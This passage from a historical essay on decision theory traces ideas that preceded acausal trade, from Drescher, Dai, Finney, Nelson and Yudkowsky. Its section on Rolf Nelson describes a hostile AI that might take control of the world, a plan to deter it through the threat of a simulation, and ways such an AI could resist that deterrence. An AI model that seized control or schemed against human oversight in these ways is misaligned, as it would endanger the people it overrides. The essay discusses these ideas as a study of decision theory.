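In both cases the benefit is already there and can't disappear. If all the visitors reason alike, they get 9 each if they would cut wood and nothing if they wouldn't. This is why Drescher thinks visitors who would cut wood have the better theory.

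The hut case differs from the predictor case in two ways. The predictor studied you in particular and filled the box because of what it found, whereas Ann didn't study Ben and may never have thought about him. A perfect predictor also ensures that nobody who would take both boxes ever sees the million, but some people find wood in a shared hut and leave none. For those people, "if I left none, there would have been none for me" is false, so Ben needs a reason to think it is true of him.

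Intuitions about such cases vary. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers in a class he taught were evidential decision theorists. After some discussion, many of them agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both were transparent, and they defended this by appealing to commitment. But being helped doesn't seem to make people cooperate when they play for money. In experiments like Shafir and Tversky's, according to figures Oesterheld quotes, 63% of people defected when they didn't know the other player's move, and 84% defected when they knew the other player had cooperated. Drescher's argument implies that this knowledge should have made no difference.

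Ordinary reciprocity can sometimes work without direct repayment too. Oesterheld describes six people in a circle, each of whom can either give the next person $5 or keep $2. If they play repeatedly and each copies what the person before them did, your generosity will eventually come back to you. But it has to pass through five other people, and if each passes it on with a probability of 90%, it gets back to you only 59% of the time. Drescher's reason for helping doesn't weaken as the circle grows, because it depends only on how well your decision matches that of the one person who can help you. It also applies when people form a line rather than a circle, as at the hut.

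### From self-interest to the golden rule

If Ben accepts the argument, he chooses as though he were deciding what everyone in his position does. He benefits from that policy when he arrives at the hut and is worse off for it when he leaves. So he should do for Cara what he would want Ann to do for him, which is the golden rule. Kant's categorical imperative, to act only on rules you could want everyone to follow, leads to the same conclusion here. Drescher observed that many authors had noticed this resemblance when writing about the Prisoner's Dilemma. He thought his analysis added a reason to follow such rules.

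Drescher acknowledged that, counting only what the act causes, it does net harm to the helper's interests and net good to someone else's. He still grounded the choice in the helper's own goals, because of what others would do if the helper acted that way. Clark described the result as an ethics of enlightened self-interest. He thought Drescher had perhaps explained the golden rule in wholly natural terms, since Drescher assumed only the physical universe and the goal-seeking machines in it. Drescher hoped such a derivation would help people decide what values to give an advanced AI, or what values to expect it to have.

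Several readers who liked *Good and Real* thought Drescher had claimed too much. Yudkowsky, who had spoken with him at length, still considered it the best book of its kind, but said on LessWrong that Drescher was trying to derive far too much "ought" from decision theory, to the point of thinking that it yields morality itself. McCluskey accepted Drescher's moral conclusions but explained them, like the money in the box, by an unfamiliar kind of causation.

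Oesterheld denied that the argument gets an "ought" from an "is". It starts from an "ought" the agent already has, such as "get what you want", and leads to some surprising ways to fulfil it. He compared this to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain, where the authorities punished people who weren't good Catholics. The egoist would be wise to behave exactly like a devout Catholic, but nobody would say she had discovered a foundation for Catholic morality.

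Drescher can reply that he openly starts from selfishness, and that deriving the golden rule from it would still be a remarkable result. A selfish person who asks why they should help a stranger usually hears about the police, their reputation or their conscience, and none of those would apply to someone like Ben if he didn't care about Cara. This reply is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If Ben explained honestly why he cut the wood, he would talk about his own warm night, and most people think a moral person would mention Cara's.

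The argument departs further from morality when the agents' goals are bad. Oesterheld imagines twenty sadists who reason alike and play a version of Hofstadter's game in which the prize is time spent torturing someone. Suppose each can either give every other player 2 hours or take 5 hours for themselves. If they all defect, they get 5 hours each, or 100 in total. If they follow Drescher's reasoning and cooperate, they get 38 hours each, or 760 in total. The argument helps the sadists cooperate, and the result is much more torture. Drescher could object only if the sadists had to count their victims among the people whose position matches their own.

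### Who is in a matching position?

No two people are in exactly the same position. Ben may be taller than Ann, or in more of a hurry. If only an exact duplicate of Ben counted as a match, there would be nobody to reciprocate, but if everybody counted, the argument would rest on a false premise, since many people will leave no wood regardless of what Ben does.

This gives Ben an opportunity to cheat. He could describe his position in a way that suits him and adopt the rule "help only those who might one day help you", which excuses him from cutting wood for Cara. But if he would adopt that rule, so would Ann, and she would then not help Ben, because he could never help her. Oesterheld cites Drescher's chapter for the general principle that any such limit gives you reason to fear that others will use a similar one to exclude you. This is a good answer to people who look for loopholes, because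 it applies subjunctive reciprocity to the choice of whom to include as well as whether to help.

Oesterheld thinks you can safely exclude one group, people who don't reason this way at all, because everyone who does can see that the rule will never be used against them. He also recognizes how far this takes the theory from ordinary morality. His example is Alice, a causal decision theorist who would defect even against her own copy. The rule would exclude her however much she could suffer, along with young children, animals and many professional philosophers.

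The argument does better at protecting weak people who reason in the right way. In another of Oesterheld's examples, an advanced civilization discovers a primitive one that it could easily destroy for its resources. The primitive civilization could never retaliate or return a favor. But if civilizations keep themselves hidden, the advanced one can't be sure that it is the strongest. A far more powerful civilization may be making the same decision about it, and if the two think alike, the advanced civilization has a reason to spare the primitive one.

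This stops working for a civilization that knows it is at the top. The hut has the same problem, because somebody must have been the first visitor. Nobody could have left wood for her, so if she knew she was first, she had no selfish reason to leave any. Only she could have left wood for the second visitor, but her position was different from his, so he has no selfish reason to leave any either. The same reasoning applies to the third visitor and everyone after. In Oesterheld's version, people choose whether to give money to the next person on a list. Cooperation fails there too, starting with the first person, once the players know their places and think this through.

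People who don't know their places in the order can avoid the collapse. Suppose there are only three visitors, each equally likely to be first, second or third, and all of them cut wood. The first loses 1 and the other two gain 9 each, because even the last visitor cuts wood, not knowing that nobody will come after her. The average gain is 17 ÷ 3, or about 5.7, so each of them would choose this policy in advance. The first visitor would regret it only after learning that she was first.

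The other remedy is to stick to the policy you would have chosen before you learned your place in the line. Decision theorists now call agents who do this updateless, and Oesterheld cites Drescher's chapter when discussing how they would keep the line of visitors cooperating. Someone who would leave the $1,000 beside an empty box would be expected to follow such a policy. The first visitor finds no wood and knows she will get nothing in return, but she should cut some anyway because of what she would have gained by arriving later. Drescher's egoist behaves much like a generous person here, but this is also the step a real egoist is most likely to reject.

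### An opponent with something to gain

Drescher approached the Prisoner's Dilemma through Newcomb's problem, and Lewis had held that the differences between the two problems were inessential. In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai argued on LessWrong that one difference mattered, and he thought it defeated the argument in Drescher's chapter. Dai had come to favor taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but he wasn't ready to cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

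Newcomb's predictor gains nothing by misleading you, and the story stipulates that you can't mislead it, but the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma has an incentive to mislead you. If you will cooperate with anyone whose choice matches yours, the other player does best if you wrongly believe that your choices match. You then cooperate, they defect, and with Drescher's payoffs they get $100 while you get nothing. So before cooperating you would have to check that the link between your choices is real, and the check may cost more than cooperation is worth. With these payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth $98 more to each player than mutual defection, so neither should spend more than that on checking. Dai worries that among ordinary people no check would be good enough, however much they spent on it.

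Yudkowsky agreed that the players' incentives differ from the predictor's, and that this could complicate the problem. But he suggested that deciding to look for a way to defect might itself count as defecting, or as defecting with some probability. If you start to wonder how to exploit someone who thinks like you, they have probably started to wonder how to exploit you. This is Hofstadter's point about Jane and the two concerts, applied to scheming. The argument has force when the players are very similar. But Yudkowsky also thought that a player might be able to defect alone and predictably get away with it, if they did so for sufficiently unusual reasons.

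Dai restated the problem by imagining two people who each build a program to play one round against the other's program. Neither program can read the other, and each person's reward depends on how well their own program does. He argued that if it isn't irrational for the two people to defect when they play in person, they should build programs that defect too, however sophisticated the programs are. A defender of Drescher would deny the premise, or say that the two designers are themselves in matching positions and should reason accordingly. But the defender would still have to show that the designers' choices are linked.

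Dai's objection applies to the step from imaginary solvers to an ethics for people, because nobody can stipulate what a stranger is like. It doesn't apply to Drescher's own example, where he stipulated that both players are correct solvers and that each knows this about the other, so neither can be deceived. It also applies less to the hut than to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ann's wood was there when Ben arrived, so she can't have tricked him by pretending that she would leave some. Ben is the one who could exploit someone, and he still has to decide whether Ann's choice was ever linked to his.

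### Reasoners who are only roughly alike

Drescher admitted in the talk that his argument assumes perfectly rational participants who know that everyone else is perfectly rational, which he called Hofstadter's superrationality assumption. He hoped that the choices of people with limited rationality would still be linked in this way, more weakly but strongly enough to justify cooperating. He knew of no fully satisfactory treatment of that question and left it open.

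The evidential calculation does extend to weaker links, as it did for Lewis's prisoners. Let d be how much more likely the other person is to cooperate if you do. As Oesterheld shows, helping is worthwhile when the benefit to the recipient is more than the cost to the helper divided by d. If each player has an 80% chance of doing what the other does, d is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, and the benefit has to be at least five thirds of the cost:

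| d | Benefit must exceed the cost by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 |

With Drescher's payoffs, cooperating costs you $1 and gives the other player $99, so d only has to be slightly more than 1%. At the hut, it has to be more than 10%. An ethics based on weak links would require people to do each other large favours when they lose little by it. It would rarely require a real sacrifice, so it would be less demanding than most moral codes.

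The calculation doesn't cover the part of Drescher's theory that goes furthest beyond Hofstadter's. Once Ben has found the wood, the probability that Ann left it is 1 whatever he does, so d is zero and no benefit to Cara is large enough. He would get a different answer only if he kept using the probabilities he had before he opened the door. Drescher recommends something similar after a lost coin toss. But then the argument from the weaker link is open to all the objections to giving something up for a benefit you already have, and also to the objection that you might well have had it anyway.

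Another problem is that few people have thought about these arguments. If Ben cuts wood because he has worked through Drescher's argument, he can infer little from his choice about visitors who have never heard of it. Oesterheld thinks that most people lack strong intuitions of this kind in everyday life, and that those who take the arguments seriously therefore don't correlate strongly with the average person.

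Drescher was more hopeful. He thought that people already act on such links. According to Oesterheld, Drescher believed that they do so without any systematic theory, so they sometimes stop when they hear plausible counterarguments. This would explain why Hofstadter's friend Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it. In a 2009 study by Fischer, people who thought the other player was more likely to choose as they did were more likely to cooperate. But people who have already decided to cooperate may simply assume that others will too, so the study doesn't show whether the belief or the decision came first.

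Oesterheld also doubts that subjunctive reciprocity matters much on Earth, even if the reasoning is sound. People mostly deal with each other repeatedly and in the open, so gratitude and reputation already give them reasons to cooperate. He adds that natural selection could have favoured people who cooperate with those who reason like them. Most people don't appear to think this way, so the advantage was probably small.

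One application Drescher discusses in the chapter avoids some of these difficulties, because everyone in the line is you. Suppose you care only about what you are experiencing now. You have no direct reason to save for your old age, and your older self can do nothing for you in return. But you are living on what your younger self saved, and that person reasoned much as you do. You are like one visitor who uses the hut every night, burns the wood left yesterday and decides each morning whether to cut more. The link between you at forty and you at thirty-nine is probably stronger than any link between two strangers. Most people care about their future anyway, so they don't need the argument, but this case is the best real example of the kind of match it requires.

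Drescher later told Dai that the book's approach to decision theory, which underlies these ideas, was inadequate and that he was starting again from a fresh perspective.

### How near is this to trade?

Ben gives something up and gets something, and he never has any contact with the person he helps. Together, the visitors to the hut exchange a great deal of firewood without making any agreement. Of the ideas before 2009 that started from Newcomb's problem, this comes closest to a working economy of favours between people who can't influence their benefactors.

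But none of Drescher's visitors is trading with anyone in particular. Ann left the wood, but not because she predicted that Ben would do something for her in return, or for anyone else. If Ben had turned out to be selfish, the wood would still have been there. In the paperclip bargain, each civilization would refuse if the other did, whereas Drescher's visitors make matching choices without responding to each other.

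They also don't need to negotiate terms. To decide how much wood to cut, Ben can ask how much he would want everyone to cut, counting both the work and the warmth. Every visitor is in the same position, so they will all get the same answer. They would have something to negotiate only if their positions differed, for example if Ann could cut wood for ten people and Ben could barely lift an axe.

Above all, Ben knows what Cara wants, because he wanted the same thing when he arrived. The golden rule relies on this. If the civilization that loves animals did for the paperclip lovers what it would like done for itself, it would take care of more animals, and the paperclip lovers would gain nothing. To help them, it would have to work out, without ever hearing from them, that they value paperclips. Drescher had little reason to consider such partners, because he was writing about people on Earth.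 In the same book he defended the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, whose branches would contain many people who can't reach each other, but Oesterheld notes that Drescher never connected the two subjects.

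## What did online discussions of copies, simulations and alien minds add before 2009?

Members of the everything-list, a mailing list about theories in which all possible universes exist, discussed stranger cases than Drescher's. They asked what you should do if you had exact copies, or if your universe was one of many. In July 2002, Wei Dai and Hal Finney disagreed there about whether copies of one person should cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

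### Players who don't know which one they are

The self-sampling assumption is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random pick from all observers. Dai had suspected that it led people with copies to make bad decisions. In *SSA and game theory*, Dai (2002) concluded that the rule was sound and that he had forgotten to combine it with game theory.

In his first example, someone called S has two copies, A and B. Each chooses option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy it is, and S receives both prizes:

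| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's choice** | A good TV | A worse TV |
| **B's choice** | A stereo | A good TV |

If S could have only one prize, it would prefer the good TV, then the worse TV, then the stereo. But S would rather have a TV and a stereo than two TVs. A copy that thinks it is equally likely to be A or B, and values each prize separately, will choose option 2 because it prefers the worse TV to the stereo. If both copies do this, S gets two TVs.

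Dai had earlier avoided this result by having each copy consider itself to be both A and B, and so compare pairs of prizes. He now used game theory to avoid it in another way. If one copy expects the other to choose option 1, choosing option 1 too gets S a good TV and a stereo. Choosing option 2 would get S either a worse TV and a stereo or two good TVs, both of which S likes less. Both copies choosing option 1 is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

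He gave up the idea of being both copies at once because he thought it went wrong when the two players wanted different things. To show this, he described an "amnesiac" Prisoner's Dilemma, with these sentences for you:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 1 year | 10 years |
| **You defect** | 3 months | 5 years |

You have lost your memory and don't know whether you are A or B. If you consider yourself to be both, you will cooperate, because a year in prison each is better than five. Dai thought this contradicted our intuitions. In his own analysis, you assume that the other player will cooperate and that you are equally likely to be A or B. Either way, you get a year by cooperating and three months by defecting, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

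Finney (2002) replied the next day in *Re: SSA and game theory*. He couldn't see what the amnesia added, because A and B have the same payoffs. He thought that evidential and causal decision theorists would disagree about the game, and that the evidential argument for cooperating was basically Hofstadter's superrationality. He also imagined someone who knows they are about to be split into two copies who will play each other, and asked whether it would be rational to decide firmly, before the copying, to cooperate.

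A causal decision theorist can say yes, because a decision made at that point causes both copies' moves. If the decision holds, each copy serves one year instead of five. But each copy could then ask, like one of Gauthier's constrained maximizers, why it shouldn't defect now.

### Two outcomes or four?

Finney's second reply (2002), sent a day later, made a stronger argument by supposing that A and B are deterministic programs. Any random numbers they need come from a generator inside the program, whose state is also copied, so A and B carry out exactly the same steps. Finney thought that Nash equilibrium was the wrong tool for this case because it assumes that the other player might choose differently from you, which here is physically impossible. He compared the other player to an image in a mirror. The game has two possible outcomes instead of four, and the better one is mutual cooperation.

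Dai and Finney agreed about the payoffs, and neither needed to say which player was which. They disagreed about whether you may hold the other player's move fixed while you vary your own. Dai held it fixed when he compared one year with three months. Finney ruled out the three-month sentence because it requires one run of a program to cooperate while an identical run defects. He had a better reason than most for applying symmetry before dominance, since two runs of the same program make even the same mistakes.

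The amnesia does matter here, because Finney relied on the players' ignorance to keep the runs identical. If someone tells one copy "you are A" and the other "you are B", the programs have different inputs and could give different outputs.

Finney's argument rules out more than he wanted, though. If a deterministic program with a fixed input can give only one output, the game has only one possible outcome, because either both runs were always going to cooperate or both were always going to defect. To treat both outcomes as possible, you have to ask what would happen if the program gave an output that it may not in fact give, so Finney, like Drescher, needed an account of such counterfactuals.

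Finney's argument is also hard to reconcile with his 2006 objection to superrationality, since mutual defection is just as symmetrical for two runs of one program. He could hold both views if he thought sharing a program was a much closer connection than being equally rational.

### A predictor that has already run you

In the same post, Finney used the idea of repeated runs to argue for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. He began with an experimenter who waits for you to choose and then goes back in a time machine to fill the boxes. Taking one box would then cause the million to be there. Finney wasn't sure whether a causal decision theorist would accept that causes can come after their effects or would still say that the boxes had already been filled.

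In his next version, which needs no time travel, you are a deterministic program. The experimenter runs you until you choose, resets you to your starting state, fills the boxes to match your choice and runs you again. You make the same choice the second time, so the prediction is always right.

If you know about this procedure, you know you will face the choice twice, in a trial run and a real run, and can't tell them apart. In the trial run, your choice has an ordinary causal effect on what the experimenter puts in the box. Finney concluded that there is a 50% chance your choice affects the contents, which he thought might justify taking one box "even from a causal analysis".

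He didn't calculate the expected value, but it strongly favours his conclusion. If this is the trial run, taking one box adds $1,000,000 to what you will find in the real run. If this is the real run, taking one box loses you $1,000. At even odds, you gain $499,500 on average. If *s* is the chance that this is the trial run, one-boxing is better when

*s* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *s*) × $1,000,

which is true whenever *s* is more than 1 in 1,001.

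Unlike most arguments for one-boxing, Finney's doesn't require causal decision theorists to give up their theory, only to change what they believe about their own situation. It would also apply to Drescher's transparent boxes if the simulated chooser has experiences like yours. Seeing the million would no longer prove that it is there, because the person in the simulation sees a million too.

A two-boxer can still reject any of three assumptions behind this argument. The first is that you care about money that only the real run will receive. Someone in the trial run who cares only about what they will experience gains nothing by leaving the $1,000, because the experimenter is about to rewind them. The second is that the predictor works by running something that could be you. If the predictor judged you from your letters, or from a rough model with no experiences, you would have no reason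 to wonder whether you were in a trial run. The third is that you can treat yourself as a random pick from the two runs, which is where the figure of 50% comes from. Dai had been questioning this kind of assumption.

The argument also gives the amnesiac prisoners no reason to cooperate, because neither copy's move causes the other's, whichever copy you are. Finney needed his claim about the number of outcomes to argue that they should cooperate.

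Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* reports that Dai later thought Finney's post came "pretty close to some of the ideas behind TDT", the timeless decision theory that Yudkowsky went on to propose. The resemblance doesn't show that Yudkowsky had read the post.

### Choosing for every universe that contains you

In March 2006 Dai approached decisions from a different direction. Dai (2006), in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, asked whether there is any difference between physical and mathematical existence. Suppose that a universe is a mathematical structure, and that you, at this moment, are a smaller structure inside it. Dai thought that an ideal decision maker in your position would:

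1. identify the structure that corresponds to its own present experience;
2. identify the larger structures that contain it;
3. decide which of those it cares about;
4. work out, for each option and each structure it cares about, what would follow there if it took that option;
5. take the option with the consequences it prefers overall.

Dai admitted that these steps might be impossible for unaided humans and offered them as an ideal for an AI or a person with computational help. He answered the opening question by saying that the difference, if any, wouldn't affect the procedure. You could decide to care only about universes that physically exist, but you couldn't tell which of the universes containing you do. Even if you could, he saw no reason you must ignore the others.

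You can follow the procedure without guessing which universe you are in. Suppose that your exact present experience occurs in two universes, and that pressing a button feeds ten people in one and takes a meal from one person in the other. You press it in both or in neither, so you ask which pair of results you prefer.

Dai's procedure seems to give Finney's answer to the amnesiac version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, though Dai's post doesn't mention the dilemma. The two prisoners have the same experience, so "what would follow if I cooperated" includes both of them cooperating. This is close to the idea of being both players at once, which Dai had rejected in 2002.

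Other members of the list had doubts. Brent Meeker thought that Dai was treating the decision maker both as a mathematical structure and as something outside it that cares and chooses. Dai replied that he was a structure that cares and chooses. He argued that such a structure couldn't skip the five steps and deduce its decision, and could find out what it would decide only by deciding. If a method for predicting your own decisions existed, someone could build an AI that applied it to itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted, so the method would be wrong about that AI.

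This supplies something Finney's argument lacked. A deterministic program has only one possible output, but it has to treat both options as open if it can't deduce that output before it finishes deciding. Dai's proof is narrower than his conclusion, because it shows only that no method can correctly predict every agent, including contrary ones. An agent with no wish to be contrary might foresee its own easy decisions, as people often do.

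Bruno Marchal objected to the first two steps. He thought you could never identify the structure that corresponds to your own first-person experience, and that even a third-person description of you would belong to infinitely many larger structures that nobody could name. He accepted the rest as an ideal.

An agent that followed Dai's procedure would care about places it could never visit and would know of them only by reasoning. An acausal trader needs both abilities. But Dai's post includes no trading partner. The other universes matter because you are in them, and nobody there responds to what you do or offers you anything. The procedure could be extended to partners in one way, which Dai didn't discuss. If a distant civilization predicts you by running an exact simulation of you, its universe contains you, and your decision has consequences there.

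According to the *Timeline*, Dai later called the post "a 2006 proto-UDT", meaning an early form of his updateless decision theory.

### Bargaining with a hostile AI

In 2007 Rolf Nelson asked how people could persuade a hostile AI to let them live when they have no power over it. He suggested that they might convince it that it could be in a simulation controlled by a friend of theirs, who would reward it for being kind and punish it for being cruel. Nelson admitted that no human would accept this reasoning, but he thought an AI might. He discussed the idea on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, and on a blog whose last post that year was *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007).

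Nelson worked out the idea with a puzzle. Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. Alice will succeed, but Bob will accidentally build a version of AIXI with limited computing power. AIXI is a theoretical agent, designed by Marcus Hutter, that maximizes only its own reward. Nobody can tell in advance which of them will succeed, so they will toss a coin to decide who builds the AI. Can anyone raise the chance of a good outcome above 50%?

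In Nelson's solution, Alice publicly promises before the toss that if she wins, her friendly AI will build AIXI inside a simulation and show it everything it would have seen if Bob had won. The friendly AI will let the simulated AIXI go on receiving its reward if it takes control but leaves people reasonably free, and will shut it off if it disregards them.

When AIXI comes to act, it can't tell whether Bob won and it is in the real world, or Alice won and it is in the simulation. Nelson set the value to AIXI of taking over completely at 1 and the value of sparing people at 0.999:

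| | Bob won, and this is real | Alice won, and this is a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **AIXI spares people** | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| **AIXI disregards people** | 1 | 0 |

If the agent gives probability *s* to being in the simulation, disregarding people is worth 1 − *s*, and sparing them is better if *s* is more than 0.001. The required odds are almost the same as in Finney's argument because the stakes have almost the same ratio. In both cases, the agent gives up a little if it is in the real world to gain about a thousand times as much if it isn't.

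AIXI gives shorter explanations a higher probability, and each extra binary digit halves that probability. Nelson calculated that the simulation hypothesis could be about ten digits longer than its rival and still be probable enough, since ten extra digits divide its probability by 1,024. He thought the two would be nearly the same length, because one describes the first powerful AI ever to exist and the other the second.

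The people in Bob's world survive because of what Alice would have done in a world where she won. Alice and the hostile AI in Bob's world can't affect each other, but each acts on a prediction of the other. Alice's AI runs AIXI to find out what it does, and AIXI has to predict that Alice's AI will keep the promise. Nelson called this second condition transparency and said it was essential, because his version of AIXI treats any situation it can't compute as having no reward.

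This is close to acausal trade, with a partner whose goals are nothing like Alice's, but it differs in two important ways. First, Alice announces her promise before the coin toss, so AIXI can learn of it by ordinary means whichever way the coin lands. AIXI also learns from the announcement which simulator to take seriously, when it could otherwise imagine others who reward the opposite behaviour. Two civilizations that had always been out of contact would have no such announcement. Second, AIXI's behaviour does cause the reward within the simulation. As in Finney's argument, the agent can act for causal reasons because it doesn't know where it is.

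Alice's motive is harder to explain. Once she has won the toss, her world is safe, and she gains nothing by using resources to run the simulation. She is like Parfit's hitchhiker after reaching the city. Nelson wanted her to build the promise into the friendly AI. He also wondered whether she could skip the detailed instructions and just give the AI the goal of "using superrationality to maximize its own a-priori probability of existence." He didn't develop this suggestion, but it shows that he connected the plan with Hofstadter's idea.

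In November Nelson proposed a more general version, the Open Promise. People would commit now to keeping a promise that nobody had written yet. Later, if things had gone well, they would ask an advanced AI which promise it would have been best to make, and keep it. The promise would have to use no more than about 0.00001 of their resources, require nothing blatantly unethical, and improve humanity's prospects by at least the same factor. Lowering the chance of destruction from 50% to just under 49.9995% would be enough.

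The Open Promise is one way to settle terms without negotiating. A hostile AI could work out which promise a later AI would choose and respond to that promise. But only the human side chooses, and the two AIs would have to agree on what counts as best. Nelson did not say what a fair exchange would be.

### Why the offer might fail

In December Nelson listed six ways in which an AI might be impossible to deter:

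- It might destroy the world before it got around to considering whether it was in a simulation.
- It might reason about probability in a way that wrongly ruled out simulations.
- Its makers, sure that their own world was real, might program it to assume the same.
- It might have evolved, and assuming that the world is real might have helped its ancestors.
- If it followed something like evidential decision theory, it might create many simulated copies of itself.
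- Its goals might refer to things outside any simulation, or include a refusal to give in to manipulation.

Nelson considered the first four irrational in one sense, because AIs in this position would do better, on average, if they accepted that they might be in a simulation. He didn't explain the fifth, but presumably the AI would create the copies so that it was more likely to be one of them than to be Alice's prisoner.

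The sixth is the most serious for trade in general. AIXI suits the plan because it maximizes a reward signal, which Alice can supply inside a simulation. An AI whose goal is to make real paperclips gains nothing from simulated ones. If it is in a simulation, it may have no influence over the number of real paperclips, so it should act as though it is in the real world. Alice could fix this only by making real paperclips outside the simulation in return for good behaviour within it, and the AI would have to expect her to do so.

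Refusing to give in could also be a sensible policy. If Alice would make her promise only when it was likely to work, she would have no reason to make one to an AI that could never respond to such promises. If she would shut the AI off regardless, refusing would gain it nothing. Each side would like its own policy to be the one the other has to take as given, but predicting each other doesn't determine whose policy that is.

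Nelson thought the plan would probably fail, but that the chance of success wasn't negligible and the stakes might make it worth trying.

Nelson had also found a precedent in philosophy. In a 2004 paper, Adam Elga described Dr. Evil learning that his opponents have made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil can't tell whether he is the duplicate. According to Nelson, Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender but was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson doubted that Elga would really surrender in that position.

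### A partner that wants only paperclips

In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that the usual story of two accomplices doesn't present people with a real Prisoner's Dilemma. Readers are supposed to pretend they are selfish, but most can't, because they care at least a little about an accomplice who would go to prison for trusting them. They don't wholly prefer exploiting the other player (T) to mutual cooperation (R), so the game they imagine is easier than the one in the payoff table. LessWrong's later rerun of the post dates it to 3 September 2008.

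To make the temptation real, Yudkowsky replaced the accomplice with an agent that nobody would want to help. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and only a certain substance can cure it. People can produce the substance only by working with a paperclip maximizer from another dimension, which wants to use it to make paperclips. Just before the connection between the dimensions collapses, each side has one chance to seize more of the substance for itself, which destroys some of it:

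| | The maximizer cooperates | The maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity cooperates** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humanity defects** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Humanity and the maximizer have never met before and never will again. The maximizer feels no pain, pleasure or sense of betrayal. Yudkowsky chose the figures to make readers indignant at the idea of giving up a billion lives for two paperclips. But both sides still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

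Making the other player a paperclip maximizer removes the motives that made Hofstadter's experiment so hard to interpret. Nobody would cooperate with it out of affection or a wish to be fair, so anyone who still cooperates needs a reason that comes from the structure of the game.

In a postscript to the edited version, Yudkowsky said he didn't think rational agents should always defect in a single round when the other player "will cooperate if it expects you to do the same." He referred readers to Newcomb's problem for some of his reasoning. He warned that readers couldn't discuss the question properly until they stopped thinking of mutual cooperation as nice in itself.

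A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post still recommended defecting, writing "Superrationality be damned". The commenter argued that humanity's choice had no causal influence on the maximizer's, because the game had only one round and the players couldn't communicate.

For an evidential decision theorist, the decision depends on how closely the two choices are linked. Cooperating loses humanity a billion lives whatever the maximizer does, and the maximizer's cooperation saves two billion. So humanity should cooperate only if doing so raises the chance of the maximizer's cooperation by more than half. If the maximizer is as likely to match cooperation as defection, the chance of a match has to be more than 75%. That is a high probability for a mind with such different goals. Nothing in the story suggests that the maximizer reasons as people do, and humanity can't infer the maximizer's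 choice from human reasoning alone.

The story also does not describe an exchange across universes. Yudkowsky specified that the maximizer cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humanity can't offer to make some in ours. Both sides are dividing a substance they produced together, and each already knows that the other exists and what it wants.

The postscript adds a player that responds to what it expects you to do. Unlike Hofstadter's players, this agent doesn't have to resemble you or share your aims, but it must be able to predict you. Humanity would also need reason to think that the maximizer could predict it and would respond to that prediction, but two parties meeting once at a collapsing nexus have had little chance to study each other.

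## Did these works lead to acausal trade, or only resemble it?

Yudkowsky published his story about the paperclip maximizer in September 2008. LessWrong opened the following February, and by March 2012 it had a reference article on acausal trade. Many of the ideas in that article have older counterparts, but similarity is weak evidence that one writer learned from another. For example, *Timeline of decision theory* has an entry for May 2007 on Joshua Von Korff's procedure, which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem but still smoking in the smoking problem. Yudkowsky wanted the same two answers from timeless decision theory, and nothing in the timeline suggests that either got the idea from the other.

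### When did people start calling it acausal trade?

The earliest firmly dated text with the name "acausal trade" is the LessWrong article. In the EA Forum's entry on the subject, Pablo, MichaelA and Gertler (2020) date it to 12 March 2012 and list Joshua Fox as its first author.

Yudkowsky discussed the subject before the article appeared. On 19 August 2009, he outlined his theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* and discussed what he called "timeless negotiations" in the comments. He thought that an agent should ignore most threats made this way, since giving in would encourage them, but should accept an offer to trade silver for gold at a rate that benefited both sides. He also supposed that AI designers in distant parts of reality were discussing the same problem with the same logic, so their decisions were correlated with ours.

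LessWrong members also used the phrase "acausal trade" in passing, probably before 2012, because people seldom write a reference article about a phrase that isn't already in use. One member gave Rolf Nelson's plan for deterring a hostile AI as an example. Another described the hostile AI as a trading partner for a friendly AI that might have existed instead. Fox's account of the background omits Nelson, even though Nelson's plan is more directly connected to the term than anything by Hofstadter or Drescher.

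### Is the LessWrong article right about Hofstadter and Drescher?

According to Fox, the concept of acausal trade emerged from the question of how to get players to cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Fox credits Hofstadter with the term "superrationality" and says Drescher developed the concept further with an ethical system called "acausal subjunctive morality".

The description of Hofstadter's work is accurate, but the Platonia dilemma is an odd example to use, because its players are trying not to get in each other's way. The letter to twenty friends is closer to trade, because everyone gains if everyone cooperates.

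The phrase "acausal subjunctive morality" is harder to trace to Drescher. He doesn't use it in the *Transcript* of his 2009 talk, and Oesterheld, who repeatedly cites the relevant chapter of *Good and Real*, calls the idea subjunctive reciprocity. The phrase may be the article's own label.

Fox also says that Drescher's approach "relies on the agents being identical or at least similar". That fairly describes Drescher's argument about the Prisoner's Dilemma, which assumes that both players solve the problem correctly. But it isn't true of his subjunctive relation in general, since Newcomb's predictor doesn't have to resemble you.

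Fox explains that each agent can use its own cooperation to infer that the other will probably cooperate. This sounds more like evidential decision theory than like Drescher, who would have you cooperate even if you already knew what the other person had done and so had nothing left to infer. Fox also omits Drescher's extension of the argument to cases where the person you help is not the person who helps you. Drescher needs that extension to get much of an ethics from his solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

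Several people wrote the article, which is another reason not to rely on its wording. When the LessWrong team republished it, they said that Fox had done most of the work and thanked eight other editors, including Nesov and Caspar42, who is apparently Oesterheld. One reader complained that it was confusing and wrong in some details. Pablo and colleagues took parts of it for their own entry in 2023, so the two aren't independent evidence.

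### Dai's route

Most of the theory in Fox's article does not come from Hofstadter or Drescher. Fox calls acausal trade a special case of updateless decision theory, which Dai had proposed in August 2009, and the article's main example depends on that theory.

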